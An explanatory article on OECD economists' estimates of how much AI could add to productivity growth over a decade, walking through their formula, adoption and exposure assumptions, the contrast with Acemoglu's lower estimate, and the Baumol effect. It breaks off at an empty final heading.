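# OECD estimates of how much AI will raise productivity growth

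## What the OECD papers estimate

Since 2024, economists led by Francesco Filippucci and Peter Gal at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, have estimated how much artificial intelligence (AI) could add to productivity growth over ten years. Their first estimates were for the United States. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, November 2024) estimates that AI could add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and equipment. The equivalent range for labour productivity growth is 0.4–0.9 points a year.

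A contribution of 0.5 percentage points raises annual growth from 1.0% to 1.5%. These small additions compound, so an extra 0.4 points a year leaves output per worker about 4% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be, and an extra 0.9 points leaves it about 9% higher.

The economists multiply the gain from AI on a single task by the share of tasks that AI can speed up greatly and by the share of firms that use it, then combine the results across sectors. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 slides on *Miracle or Myth?* set out the main scenarios. In the cautious one, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, and AI can do no more than language models (text-producing systems such as ChatGPT) could do in 2023. In the favourable one, 40% of firms use it and also have software built on top of those models. The estimates range from 0.25 to 0.6 because the scenarios make different assumptions,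 so the range is not a statistical margin of error.

### Total factor productivity and labour productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It rises when people work more efficiently or get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), also called multifactor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises only when the same people produce more with the same machines and buildings.

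Suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts a month, and AI lets the same lawyers draft 110 with the same offices and computers. Labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) both rise by 10%. If the firm then finds it worthwhile to invest in better equipment, and output reaches 115 contracts, labour productivity has risen by a total of 15%. TFP has still risen by only 10%, because the last five contracts came from additional capital.

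The OECD papers first estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP). Most experiments on AI at work measure time saved, and a worker who finishes a task sooner also frees the desk and the computer for other uses. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, therefore treat the gain as a saving of both labour and capital. They multiply the TFP gain by 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity, which turns the 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6 into 0.4 (rounded from 0.375) to 0.9. The extra 0.5 in the multiplier accounts for investment, because higher TFP raises the return on new capital and firms buy more of it.

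Textbook growth theory yields a multiplier of about this size. In the standard model,

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per worker,

where α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In the long run capital per worker grows at the same rate as output per worker. Substituting one for the other gives

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − α).

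With α at one third, a conventional value for rich countries, a point of TFP growth becomes 1.5 points of labour productivity growth.

Filippucci and colleagues call the multiplier "simplistic" and apply it outside their model. Its weakness is that it describes an economy in which investment has fully caught up with the new technology, whereas the estimates cover only ten years. If many firms adopt AI late in the decade, some of the matching investment will come after the decade ends. The TFP range is therefore more reliable than the range calculated with the multiplier.

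### The papers and the moving US range

In April 2024, Filippucci, Gal, Cecilia Jona-Lasinio, Alvaro Leandro and Giuseppe Nicoletti published the first paper in the series, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*. It reviewed the ways AI might raise productivity but gave no headline estimate. They found encouraging evidence for individual workers and firms but judged the long-run effect on whole economies uncertain. For instance, gains at the leading firms might not spread to the rest, or workers might end up in sectors where productivity hardly grows. Filippucci and Gal then wrote *Miracle or Myth?* with Matthias Schief, also of the OECD, to estimate the size of the effect.

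Two publications followed in 2025. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), a review article in the *International Productivity Monitor*, drew on OECD work and related studies. It estimated that AI would add 0.3–0.7 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), published in June, covered the group of seven large advanced economies. It estimated a gain of 0.4–1.3 points for the United States and the United Kingdom, measured in labour productivity growth rather than TFP growth.

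The original three authors, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), estimated gains for the United States again in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, a short article in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, a journal of the American Economic Association. They projected gains for 65 American industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The abstract of the conference version, as quoted by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, also gives a lower end of 0.3 points.

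The March 2026 trade paper, *AI Meets Trade*, covers all OECD and G20 members, a wider group that includes China and India. Muhammed Yildirim of Harvard University's Growth Lab joined Filippucci, Gal, Laengle and Schief in writing it.

None of these estimates is an official OECD forecast. The April 2024 review, the G7 paper, the trade paper and *Miracle or Myth?* are working papers. The OECD states that its working papers "describe preliminary results or research in progress" and do not represent the views of the organisation or its members. The other two are journal articles published under their authors' own names.

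The table gives the headline figures for the United States, in percentage points of annual growth over ten years.

| Publication | Date | TFP growth | Labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Miracle or Myth?* | November 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, review article | Spring 2025 | 0.3–0.7 | – |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 paper | June 2025 | – | 0.4–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, AEA article | 2026 | up to 0.9 | – |

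The columns can't be compared directly because one gives labour productivity growth and the other gives TFP growth. The figure 0.9 appears at the top as labour productivity and at the bottom as TFP, so the match doesn't mean that the estimate stayed the same. Comparing the November 2024 TFP range of 0.25–0.6 points with the June 2025 labour productivity range of 0.4–1.3 would overstate the increase. Dividing the June 2025 range by 1.5 gives roughly 0.3–0.9 points of TFP growth, the same as in the conference version of the AEA article. The top of the TFP range therefore rose by about half between November 2024 and June 2025 and stayed there, while the bottom hardly moved.

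Most of that rise seems to come from assuming wider adoption. The 2024 paper let adoption reach at most 40% of firms, the level that computers and the internet reached about ten years after their breakthrough. The G7 paper added a faster case, modelled on mobile phones, in which adoption in the United States reaches about 60%. Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, raising adoption from 40% to 60% raises the result by half. The assumed gain on a single task stayed at 30%, so the higher figure does not reflect a finding that AI is more useful to the firms that have it. Adoption data give the higher figure some support. According to Filippucci and colleagues, the share of businesses using AI grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union, a pace that would lead to about 60% in ten years.

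The trade paper does not belong in the table because it estimates gains in real income per head, which also depends on the prices a country pays for imports and gets for exports. For a group of high-gaining countries that includes the United States, it puts AI's contribution at 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year. It also includes only the gains still to come from a further rise in adoption, while the earlier papers included all the gains from the level of adoption at the end of the decade. Its 1.2 points therefore don't show that the economists had become slightly more pessimistic since the G7 paper's estimate of 1.3.

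Other economists have published estimates well outside these ranges. Daron Acemoglu, whose method the OECD papers adapt, estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Early studies from McKinsey and Goldman Sachs gave higher estimates than the OECD's.

### A contribution under stated conditions

Each of these figures estimates how much AI would add to annual growth if it had certain abilities and a certain share of firms adopted it. Total growth also depends on many other factors, such as education and other new technology. In the trade paper, Filippucci and colleagues say that they do not aim to forecast overall income growth. They also warn against simply adding their estimates to existing projections, because those usually already assume some continued technological progress.

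A finance ministry might project labour productivity growth of 1.5% a year because that was the average of the past thirty years. Those years included the spread of the internet and smartphones, so the projection already assumes a similar boost from new technology, which AI may provide. Adding 0.9 points for AI to reach 2.4% would be right only if all other sources of growth could deliver the full 1.5% on their own. To the extent that AI replaces the fading contribution of older technologies, adding the 0.9 points counts the same growth twice.

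The annual figures are also averages over a decade, and the gains may not arrive evenly. Filippucci and colleagues think growth may be modest at first, while firms experiment with new ways of working, and faster once successful methods spread. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. The OECD model does not include a J-curve, but because one is possible, weak growth in the first few years would not refute the estimates.

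### How large the numbers are

Across the OECD, productivity has grown by 1–1.5% a year over the past decades, a pace that Filippucci and colleagues describe as weak. An additional 0.4 points of labour productivity growth would raise that rate by at least a quarter, and 0.9 points would nearly double a rate of 1%. This comparison slightly overstates AI's relative contribution, because it compares an estimate for the United States with the average of a slower-growing group. According to the OECD, American labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2024, while more than half of the member countries recorded growth below 1%. The same 0.4 to 0.9 points would raise the American rate by about a fifth to two fifths.

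In most of their scenarios, the OECD economists expect AI to add less to annual productivity growth over a decade than computers and the internet added in the United States during the boom that began in the mid-1990s. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that those technologies contributed about 1–1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. The 2024 range for AI lies wholly below that. The G7 paper's range overlaps with it only at the top, where AI is adopted as fast as mobile phones were. The comparison is inexact because the 1990s figure includes the great advances in making computers and chips, while the OECD papers count what firms gain by using AI but not improvements in producing it.

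Recent US productivity growth has been respectable. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, the usual official measure, rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave the higher figure of 3.6%, which is the change over that one quarter at an annual rate. Quarterly rates vary too much to be relied on heavily. A year earlier, the first estimate of the quarterly rate was 4.9%, but The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* put growth over the preceding twelve months at 1.9%.

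No one can yet say how much of this growth is due to AI, and growth has not clearly accelerated. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put average growth over the current business cycle, which began before the pandemic, at 2.2% a year. Growth over the latest twelve months was therefore about average for a period that started well before ChatGPT existed. The bureau had just revised that average up from 2.0%, partly because it lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That 0.2-point revision is half the contribution that the OECD economists expect from AI in their cautious scenario.

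The papers' arithmetic also implies that the effect so far should be small. About 4% of American firms used AI in their core business in 2024. With a 30% gain on each task, and even if AI could help with 60% of tasks, that much adoption would raise the level of TFP by only 0.7% (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.04), spread over all the years of adoption. Ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide an effect of that size.

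The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* reports that labour productivity growth across member countries rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 1.2% in 2024. This could be an early effect of AI, though the OECD calls the evidence "far from conclusive" and adds that official statistics may not fully capture spending on intangible assets. If AI were already making whole economies more efficient, the improvement should appear in total factor productivity (TFP). In 2024, however, TFP subtracted from growth in 14 of the 21 countries for which the OECD had the necessary data.

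## From gains on single tasks to gains in whole sectors

For each sector of the economy, the OECD economists multiply three numbers:

sector gain over ten years = task-level gain × exposure × adoption.

The task-level gain is the assumed 30%, exposure is the share of the sector's tasks that AI could speed up greatly, and adoption counts only firms that use AI regularly in their core business.

In finance, software and similar services, Filippucci and colleagues put exposure at about 50% with the language models of 2023 alone (the baseline) and about 80% with software built on them (the expanded measure). The cautious scenario combines baseline exposure with 23% adoption, which gives a gain of 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 3.5% over ten years. The favourable scenario combines expanded exposure with 40% adoption, which gives 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 9.6%. These gains are roughly 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points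 a year. In farming or construction, where exposure is about 10% to 30%, the same calculations give 0.7% and 3.6% over the decade.

Errors in the inputs multiply too. If the true value of each of the three inputs were a quarter higher than estimated, the sector gain would nearly double, because 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95.

### The gain on a single task

In the *Supplemental Appendix* to their 2026 article, Filippucci, Gal and Schief reviewed seven studies of people working with and without AI. Six were randomised trials. The seventh, at the Chinese company Ant Group, compared changes in output between groups of programmers.

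| Task and participants | Reported effect | Equivalent rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, call-centre staff mostly in the Philippines | 15% more output | 15% |
| Email writing and similar tasks, British adults | 29% less time | 41% |
| Business consulting, US consultants | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Professional writing, US graduates | 40% less time | 67% |
| Coding, staff at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm | 26% more output | 26% |
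| Coding, programmers at Ant Group | 53% more output (log scale) | 70% |
| Coding, developers from the US firm Upwork | 56% less time | 126% |

The reported effects average 37%, or 31% without the three coding studies. The last column is higher because cutting the time a task takes by a given percentage raises output by a larger percentage. A writer who needs an hour for each report finishes six in six hours. If AI cuts the time by 40%, each report takes 36 minutes and the writer finishes ten, which is 67% more. In general, saving a share s of the time raises output by 1 ÷ (1 − s) − 1. The difference is tiny for small savings (10% less time means 11% more output) but very large for the Upwork programmers.

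Earlier papers, including Acemoglu's, treated a 40% saving of time as a 40% rise in productivity. Expressing every result as a gain in output raises the average to about 55%, although the appendix gives 57% in its table and "around 50%" in its text. Excluding coding tasks, the average is 41%.

However, putting the converted figures straight into the formula overstates the gain. Suppose writing takes up half of a firm's working time, and AI cuts the time for it by 40%. Total working time falls by 20%, so the firm can produce 25% more if it keeps the same mix of work. Multiplying the converted figure of 67% by one half would instead give 33%. The case for raising the OECD's 30% is therefore weaker than an average of 55% suggests.

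The economists explain the 30% in two ways. In the G7 and trade papers, they call it the average of the three most precise results. In the appendix, they say it is close to the average when coding is excluded and to the figure Acemoglu assumed. The three most precise results in the appendix are 15%, 29% and 39%, which average 28%, so both explanations give about the same figure. But the 39% is a gain in the quality of the consultants' answers on a task well within the AI model's abilities, which is not the same as more output from the same inputs.

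Filippucci and colleagues regard 30% as relatively conservative because several of the studies found better quality as well as time savings, and because later models may bring larger gains. They also cite a 2025 study of legal work that found gains of 34% to 140%, which they left out of the average.

### Which tasks AI can speed up

Both the baseline and the expanded measure of exposure come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock rated the tasks listed in O*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation. A task counts as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. The study includes ratings from people and from the language model GPT-4, but the OECD economists use only the human ratings because GPT-4's ratings changed somewhat with the wording of the instructions.

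To turn the ratings into sector figures, the economists first calculate the share of each occupation's tasks that is exposed to AI, giving core tasks double weight. They then average these shares across each industry, weighting each occupation by how many people work in it.

Suppose an accountant has three core tasks and two minor ones, and AI could halve the time for two of the core tasks and one minor task. Core tasks count double, so the occupation's exposure is (2 + 2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1), or 62.5%. If accountants make up 60% of an industry's workforce and everyone else has an exposure of 20%, the industry's exposure is 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 20% = 45.5%. The actual baseline average across OECD and G20 countries is 45% for professional services and 52% for computing and information services, which have the highest average.

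This method counts tasks rather than hours, so a core task that takes an accountant a whole afternoon has the same weight as one that takes ten minutes.

The task-level gain also doesn't match the definition of exposure well. Halving the time for a task doubles output, but the formula uses a gain of only 30% for an exposed task and none for a task on which AI saves a quarter of the time. If the raters were right about what AI can do, both choices make the estimates too low. The experiments give some reason to doubt the raters, though. Only one of the seven, the Upwork coding trial, found that AI cut the time by more than half, even though researchers had tested AI on work that seemed to suit it.

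### How many firms will use AI

The economists base their adoption rates for AI on how earlier technologies spread. They count from when each technology became easy to use, which they date to the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI. The 23% in the cautious scenario is the share of American firms that used electricity ten years after that point. The 40% path follows computers and the internet, and the 60% path follows mobile phones, though the mobile-phone figure is a share of people because no data exist for firms.

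Filippucci and colleagues concentrate on the 40% path because a firm may have to reorganise its data, train its staff and change how it works before AI becomes part of its core business, whereas a person can start using a phone in an afternoon. In favour of the faster path, they point out that the price of using AI models of a given quality fell by about 80% in two years.

In the trade paper, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few firms remain to join:

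adoption in year t = 80% ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

Here k sets the speed of adoption, m is the year adoption reaches 40%, and 80% is the assumed long-run ceiling. On the mobile-phone path, American adoption rises from about 6% in 2024 to 63% in 2034. The 6% is adjusted to exclude firms with fewer than ten workers.

The economists' projection of roughly 60% adoption, based on the 2024–25 rise, depends heavily on that one year's growth. If adoption starts at 4% with the same ceiling, a first-year rise of 50% leads to about 64% after ten years, while a first-year rise of 30% leads to only 37%.

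### What American firms report now

The best evidence on adoption so far is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, conducted every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, which is close to the OECD definition. Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption grew 68% over the year to that September, faster than the 50% in the OECD projection.

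In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question on AI use. It now asks whether a firm uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm that uses AI only to answer customers' queries now counts. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said yes (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Most of the jump from 10% comes from the new wording, because three more months at the earlier pace would have added less than two points. Using the new figure in the OECD formula would mix two definitions of AI use.

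Firms in the same survey expected use to reach 20% to 23% within six months, which would be growth of about a third a year. These expectations are somewhat credible, because the Federal Reserve found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 matched what they had done by the end of June. That growth is slower than before, but the mobile-phone curve also rises by about a third in the year after it passes 18%. The recent figures are therefore consistent with the fast path, but only for the looser measure of use.

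The share of firms using AI probably understates how much of the economy uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32% of workers. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used it, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Large firms also produce more, so their use of AI should count for more in a sector's productivity.

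A different simplification makes the estimates too high, because the formula treats each adopting firm as if it used AI for every task that AI could speed up. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally measure how intensively firms use AI across those tasks, but statistical agencies don't collect such data. Surveys of workers can help fill the gap. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, though this includes people who only draft an occasional email with it. The OECD's own surveys, repeated in 2026 with over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers, cover how firms adopt AI and what it is like to work with it.

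### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu uses nearly the same formula to estimate a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worth using for 23% of those, so AI changes 4.6% of the economy's work. The 23% comes from a study of which tasks firms could profitably automate with computer vision (software that interprets images), and it matches the OECD's low adoption rate only by coincidence.

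Acemoglu also applies the saving only to labour costs. Labour accounts for roughly 60% of costs, so a 30% saving on labour raises TFP by about 18%. The OECD economists apply the 30% to all inputs, including capital.

The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with the OECD's in steps. It uses a task-level gain of 30% throughout because Acemoglu and the OECD differ little on this figure. The OECD rows use round exposure figures of 35% and 55%, which suit an economy with large knowledge-intensive services. The table leaves out the effects that sectors have on one another.

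| Inputs | Share of work affected | Costs that fall | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% × 23% = 4.6% | Labour | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| Acemoglu, but with savings on all inputs | 4.6% | All | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| OECD cautious | 35% × 23% = 8% | All | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| OECD favourable | 55% × 40% = 22% | All | 6.6% | 0.64 |

Extending the saving to all inputs multiplies Acemoglu's result by about 1.7. Replacing his share of affected work with the OECD's cautious share multiplies it by about 1.7 again. In the favourable scenario, the share of work affected is nearly five times as large as Acemoglu's, which accounts for most of the gap between that scenario's result and his.

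The OECD has the better case on the share of work, because the cost of computer vision is a poor guide to the cost of language models. A firm that wants computer vision may have to pay for a system built for its own premises, but it can rent a language model ready-made. The OECD's assumption about the inputs saved is most realistic in the office-based services where exposure is highest. When lawyers work faster, for example, the same rooms and computers serve more clients. Acemoglu's treatment is closer to the truth in a power station, where faster paperwork does not make the turbines produce more electricity.

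*Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu presents his estimate as AI's overall effect on the economy while leaving out the most important channels. The OECD estimates have a similar limit. Filippucci and colleagues say that new business models and entirely new tasks could add to the gains, and that misuse, such as cyberattacks with AI, could reduce them, but they include none of these effects in the calculation.

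### Are the inputs too low or too high?

The exposure ratings reflect what the language models of 2023 could do. AI agents, which carry out long series of steps with little supervision, can now do work that those models could not. The OECD economists use the expanded measure to allow for progress, and consider it better suited to a ten-year projection. Exposure in knowledge-intensive services is already 80% on this measure, so raising it to 100% would lift the sector's gain in the favourable scenario only from 9.6% to 12%.

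The task-level gain has much more room to rise. If agents doubled output on the same tasks, the sector gain would be 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%. All seven experiments took place between 2020 and 2023, and the customer service trial predates ChatGPT, so the 30% gain is the input that newer AI is most likely to have exceeded.

The estimate may also be too high. Researchers may have studied the tasks on which AI looked most promising, and a gain in a trial may shrink when a whole company tries to reproduce it. Challapally and colleagues (2025) found that many firms experiment with AI but few get beyond pilots to large productivity gains. The OECD economists also don't subtract the cost of producing AI, which may be small for a chatbot that helps with a letter but considerable for agents that run for hours.

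Filippucci and colleagues reply that they chose a cautious figure for this reason, and that ten years give firms time to learn from early adopters. New firms can also build their business around AI instead of fitting it into old routines. The reply is fairly convincing on abandoned pilots, because these are failures of adoption and the strict definition already leaves out firms that only experiment. It is less convincing on firms that use AI regularly but gain little from it, because the formula still applies the full 30% to them.

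Early evidence from firms supports the pattern of the OECD's estimates more than their size. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of corporate executives, finds that labour productivity has risen, with the largest gains in finance and high-skill services. The gains come mainly from higher TFP rather than extra equipment, which supports the OECD's decision to treat gains from AI as TFP. But executives perceive larger gains than the measured ones, possibly because revenue takes time to rise.

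Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that American industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, but that AI adoption explains little of the overall pickup since late 2022. The formula implies a small effect while adoption is still low.

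## From sectors to the whole economy, and the Baumol effect

The simplest way to estimate the gain for the whole economy is to average the sector gains, weighting each sector by its share of GDP. If knowledge-intensive services made up 30% of an economy and gained 9.6% over ten years, while everything else gained 3.6%, the economy-wide gain would be 0.3 × 9.6% + 0.7 × 3.6% = 5.4%.

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a sum of this kind is accurate for small gains in an efficient economy. His theorem uses sectors' sizes before the gains. Large, uneven gains change those sizes, so the OECD economists treat the sum as a first approximation. Their total in *Miracle or Myth?* combines a direct effect (the weighted sum), an input-output multiplier and a Baumol effect.

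The input-output multiplier arises because sectors buy from one another. Suppose law firms produce services worth 50, selling 30 to households and 20 to manufacturers. The manufacturers add 50 of their own work and sell goods worth 70. GDP is 100, half from each sector. If both sectors become 10% more productive, weighting their gains by their shares of GDP gives 10%. But the manufacturers gain twice, since they work more efficiently and also pay less for legal services. Weighting each gain by the sector's sales relative to GDP captures this and gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.7 × 10% = 12%, so the multiplier effect adds 2 percentage points.

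The multiplier works only if law firms pass their savings on to clients. In their 2025 review, Filippucci and colleagues list market concentration and algorithmic collusion (pricing software that keeps prices high) among the risks of AI, and either could weaken the multiplier.

The multiplier may add little to the estimated US gain. The rough calculation in the comparison with Acemoglu left out these linkages and still gave 0.24 and 0.64 percentage points a year, close to the OECD's 0.25 and 0.6. The other possibility is that average US exposure is lower than the round figures of 35% and 55% used in that calculation.

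The Baumol effect is the loss of aggregate growth when fast-improving sectors shrink as a share of GDP. William Baumol described it in 1967. Historically, labour has moved from manufacturing, where productivity grew quickly, to services, where it grew slowly. *Miracle or Myth?* combines the three parts in one equation:

TFP growth = Σ (λᵢ × gain in sector i) + Baumol effect.

Here λᵢ is sector i's sales divided by GDP, so the sum covers both the direct effect and the multiplier. The Baumol effect is usually negative.

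To calculate it, the economists use a model of how buyers and producers react to price changes, which David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi published in 2019. In the model, each sector combines labour and capital, treated as a single input, with purchases from other sectors, and households divide their spending among all the sectors' products. The size of each sector and its purchases from the others come from national accounts. Elasticities of substitution, mostly standard values from earlier research, determine how readily firms and households switch to whatever becomes cheaper. The 2024 version leaves out international trade, which Filippucci and colleagues added in 2026.

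### A two-sector example

The appendix to the 2026 article has a simplified model that makes the Baumol effect easy to calculate. Take two sectors of equal size, each with half the workers, and let productivity double in one of them. If A is productivity in the improving sector relative to its starting level, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, total output relative to its starting level is

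(½ × A^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

when workers can move between sectors. When they cannot, (σ−1)/σ replaces σ−1 in both places. With A = 2, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Can workers move? | Rise in total output | Improving sector's share of GDP | Its price relative to the other sector's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | 41.4% | 50% | One half |
| 0.5 | Yes | 37.3% | 41.4% | One half |
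| 0.5 | No | 33.3% | 33.3% | One quarter |

With an elasticity of 1, when the price falls, buyers buy just enough more to keep their spending on each sector the same. The shares stay at 50%, so there is no Baumol effect. Output rises by 41.4%, less than 50%, the simple average of 100% and zero, because extra units are worth less to buyers as a product becomes plentiful.

With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers want only a little more of the cheaper product and spend much of what they save on the other one. The improving sector's share of GDP falls, and the Baumol effect lowers output growth by 4.1 percentage points if workers can move between sectors and 8.1 if they cannot. The effect is positive when the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 2 and mobile workers, output would grow by 50%, because buyers would shift spending towards the improving sector until it made up two thirds of GDP.

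The loss is larger when workers stay in the improving sector, even though a worker who leaves moves from a job that now produces two units an hour to one that produces one. At the old prices, total output would rise by 50% if everyone stayed and by only 41.4% if some left, so a government might conclude that it should keep workers where productivity is growing fastest.

Filippucci and colleagues explain that this reasoning ignores the change in prices. They divide growth in labour productivity into growth within sectors, the movement of workers and the change in relative prices. Their formula gives these contributions for an elasticity of 0.5, in percentage points:

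| | Workers can move | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within sectors | +50.0 | +50.0 |
| Movement of workers | −8.6 | 0 |
| Change in relative prices | −4.2 | −16.7 |
| Rise in total output (rounded) | +37.3 | +33.3 |

If no workers change sectors, the improving sector doubles its output and has to cut its relative price by three quarters to sell it all. The other sector's output stays the same, although buyers now want more of it. If workers can move, output rises by about 66% in the improving sector and 17% in the other, because the improving sector needs fewer workers and some of them move to the other.

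If AI lets accountants do twice as much work but their clients need only slightly more accounting, keeping every accountant in the profession would produce a glut of cheap audits. Some accountants would add more value in health care, even if productivity there never improves. The slides on *Miracle or Myth?* therefore recommend retraining and well-functioning capital markets to help workers and investment move between sectors.

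The argument assumes a competitive economy in which workers who change sector are as productive as the people already there. A former accountant may need years to become a good nurse, and the gain from moving is smaller until then. The example also compares completely free movement with no movement, but over a decade only some workers would move.

### The five scenarios

*Miracle or Myth?* applies the full model to three main scenarios and two more extreme ones. In scenarios 1 and 2, the elasticity between sectors is close to 1, and labour and capital move freely. In scenarios 3 to 5, the elasticity is very low, and labour and capital cannot move.

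| Scenario | Task-level gain | Exposure | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low adoption | 30% | Baseline | 23% | About 0.25 points of TFP growth a year |
| 2. High adoption, expanded capabilities | 30% | Expanded | 40% | About 0.6 points |
| 3. As 2, with uneven gains and frictions | 30% | Expanded | 40% on average, higher in knowledge-intensive sectors | Between 0.25 and 0.6 points, after a negative Baumol effect |
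| 4. Very large, concentrated gains | 100% in the most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | Baseline | 40% | Baumol effect removes a third of the gain |
| 5. AI with robotics | 30% | Expanded, plus physical tasks | 40% | Larger gain, no Baumol effect |

Scenarios 1 and 2 are the cautious and favourable cases described earlier. Scenario 3 changes several assumptions at once. Adoption is faster in the sectors that already use AI most, such as finance and information technology. That alone would raise the simple sum, because those sectors have the most tasks that AI can speed up. Inelastic demand and immobile workers lower the total again.

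In scenario 4, gains are concentrated in a few sectors, as they were during the computer boom of the 1990s. Four sectors have the 100% gain: information technology services, finance, professional services, and publishing and media. Filippucci, Gal and Schief also count four in their column *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, but the 2025 slides give three.

The column describes the 100% as growth in the sectors' total factor productivity, but the slides list it as the gain on a single task. The slides' version better explains the 14% assumed elsewhere, because if the four sectors are about a fifth of the economy, the average task-level gain is close to the usual 30% (0.19 × 100% + 0.81 × 14%). Under that version, a sector with 50% exposure would gain 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% over ten years. Even that much smaller gain would be enough for a sizeable Baumol effect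 if demand were very inelastic and workers did not move between sectors.

Scenario 5 adds robots and has the same frictions as scenario 4. The economists estimate how much physical work robots could do in each sector from the share of its occupations that involve a lot of routine manual work. Those occupations are mostly in sectors where language models help little, such as farming, so adding robots spreads the gains much more evenly. When productivity rises by the same proportion everywhere, relative prices stay the same and workers have no reason to move between sectors. In the two-sector example, doubling productivity in both sectors would double output whatever the elasticity.

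### How large the Baumol effect is likely to be

Filippucci and colleagues now put less weight on the Baumol effect than they once did. In an earlier abstract, reproduced by himaginary, they concluded that uneven growth could reduce the aggregate gains, especially if elasticities were low and the movement of labour and capital was limited. In their 2026 article, they find that the effect stays small if either the elasticity is high enough or labour and capital can move freely. Their abstract for *AI and Productivity*, a 2026 American Economic Association conference session, specifies an elasticity close to 1.

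In the two-sector example, the Baumol effect is very small at the gains the OECD usually assumes. If productivity rises over a decade by 9.6% in one half of the economy and 3.6% in the other, output rises by 6.56% with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no movement of workers, output rises by 6.52%, so the Baumol effect removes less than a hundredth of the gain. The loss increases roughly with the square of the gap between the sectors' productivity gains, which is why it was much larger when productivity doubled in one sector.

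The Baumol effect can be important when the gap between sectors' gains is wider and demand is also more rigid. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* estimates ten-year gains of up to 15–20% in knowledge-intensive services and as little as 1–2% in manual work. At the midpoints of these ranges, an economy split equally between the two would gain 9.2% with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were 0.1 and workers did not move between sectors, the gain would be about a quarter smaller, at 6.8%.

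American computer manufacturing is an encouraging precedent. According to the slides on *Miracle or Myth?*, TFP in the manufacture of computers, electronics and optical products rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the sector's share of value added fell only from 2.2% to 1.7%, because buyers bought far more computing as prices fell. In the two-sector model, that decline in share implies an elasticity of about 0.9.

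The sector's shrinking share reduced the gain in national output by relatively little. A ninefold rise in the sector's productivity would have added about 5.0% to national output over the twelve years at its starting share, and 4.4% at the average of its starting and final shares.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief suggest in their column that demand for legal and accounting services could be particularly insensitive to price. People found many new uses for cheap computing, but a company that has to file one set of accounts a year will not file more because the price falls. Cheaper legal advice, though, could attract people who now go without it. The elasticity for these services matters more than the average for the whole economy, and the history of computers is weak evidence about it.

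### What the model leaves out

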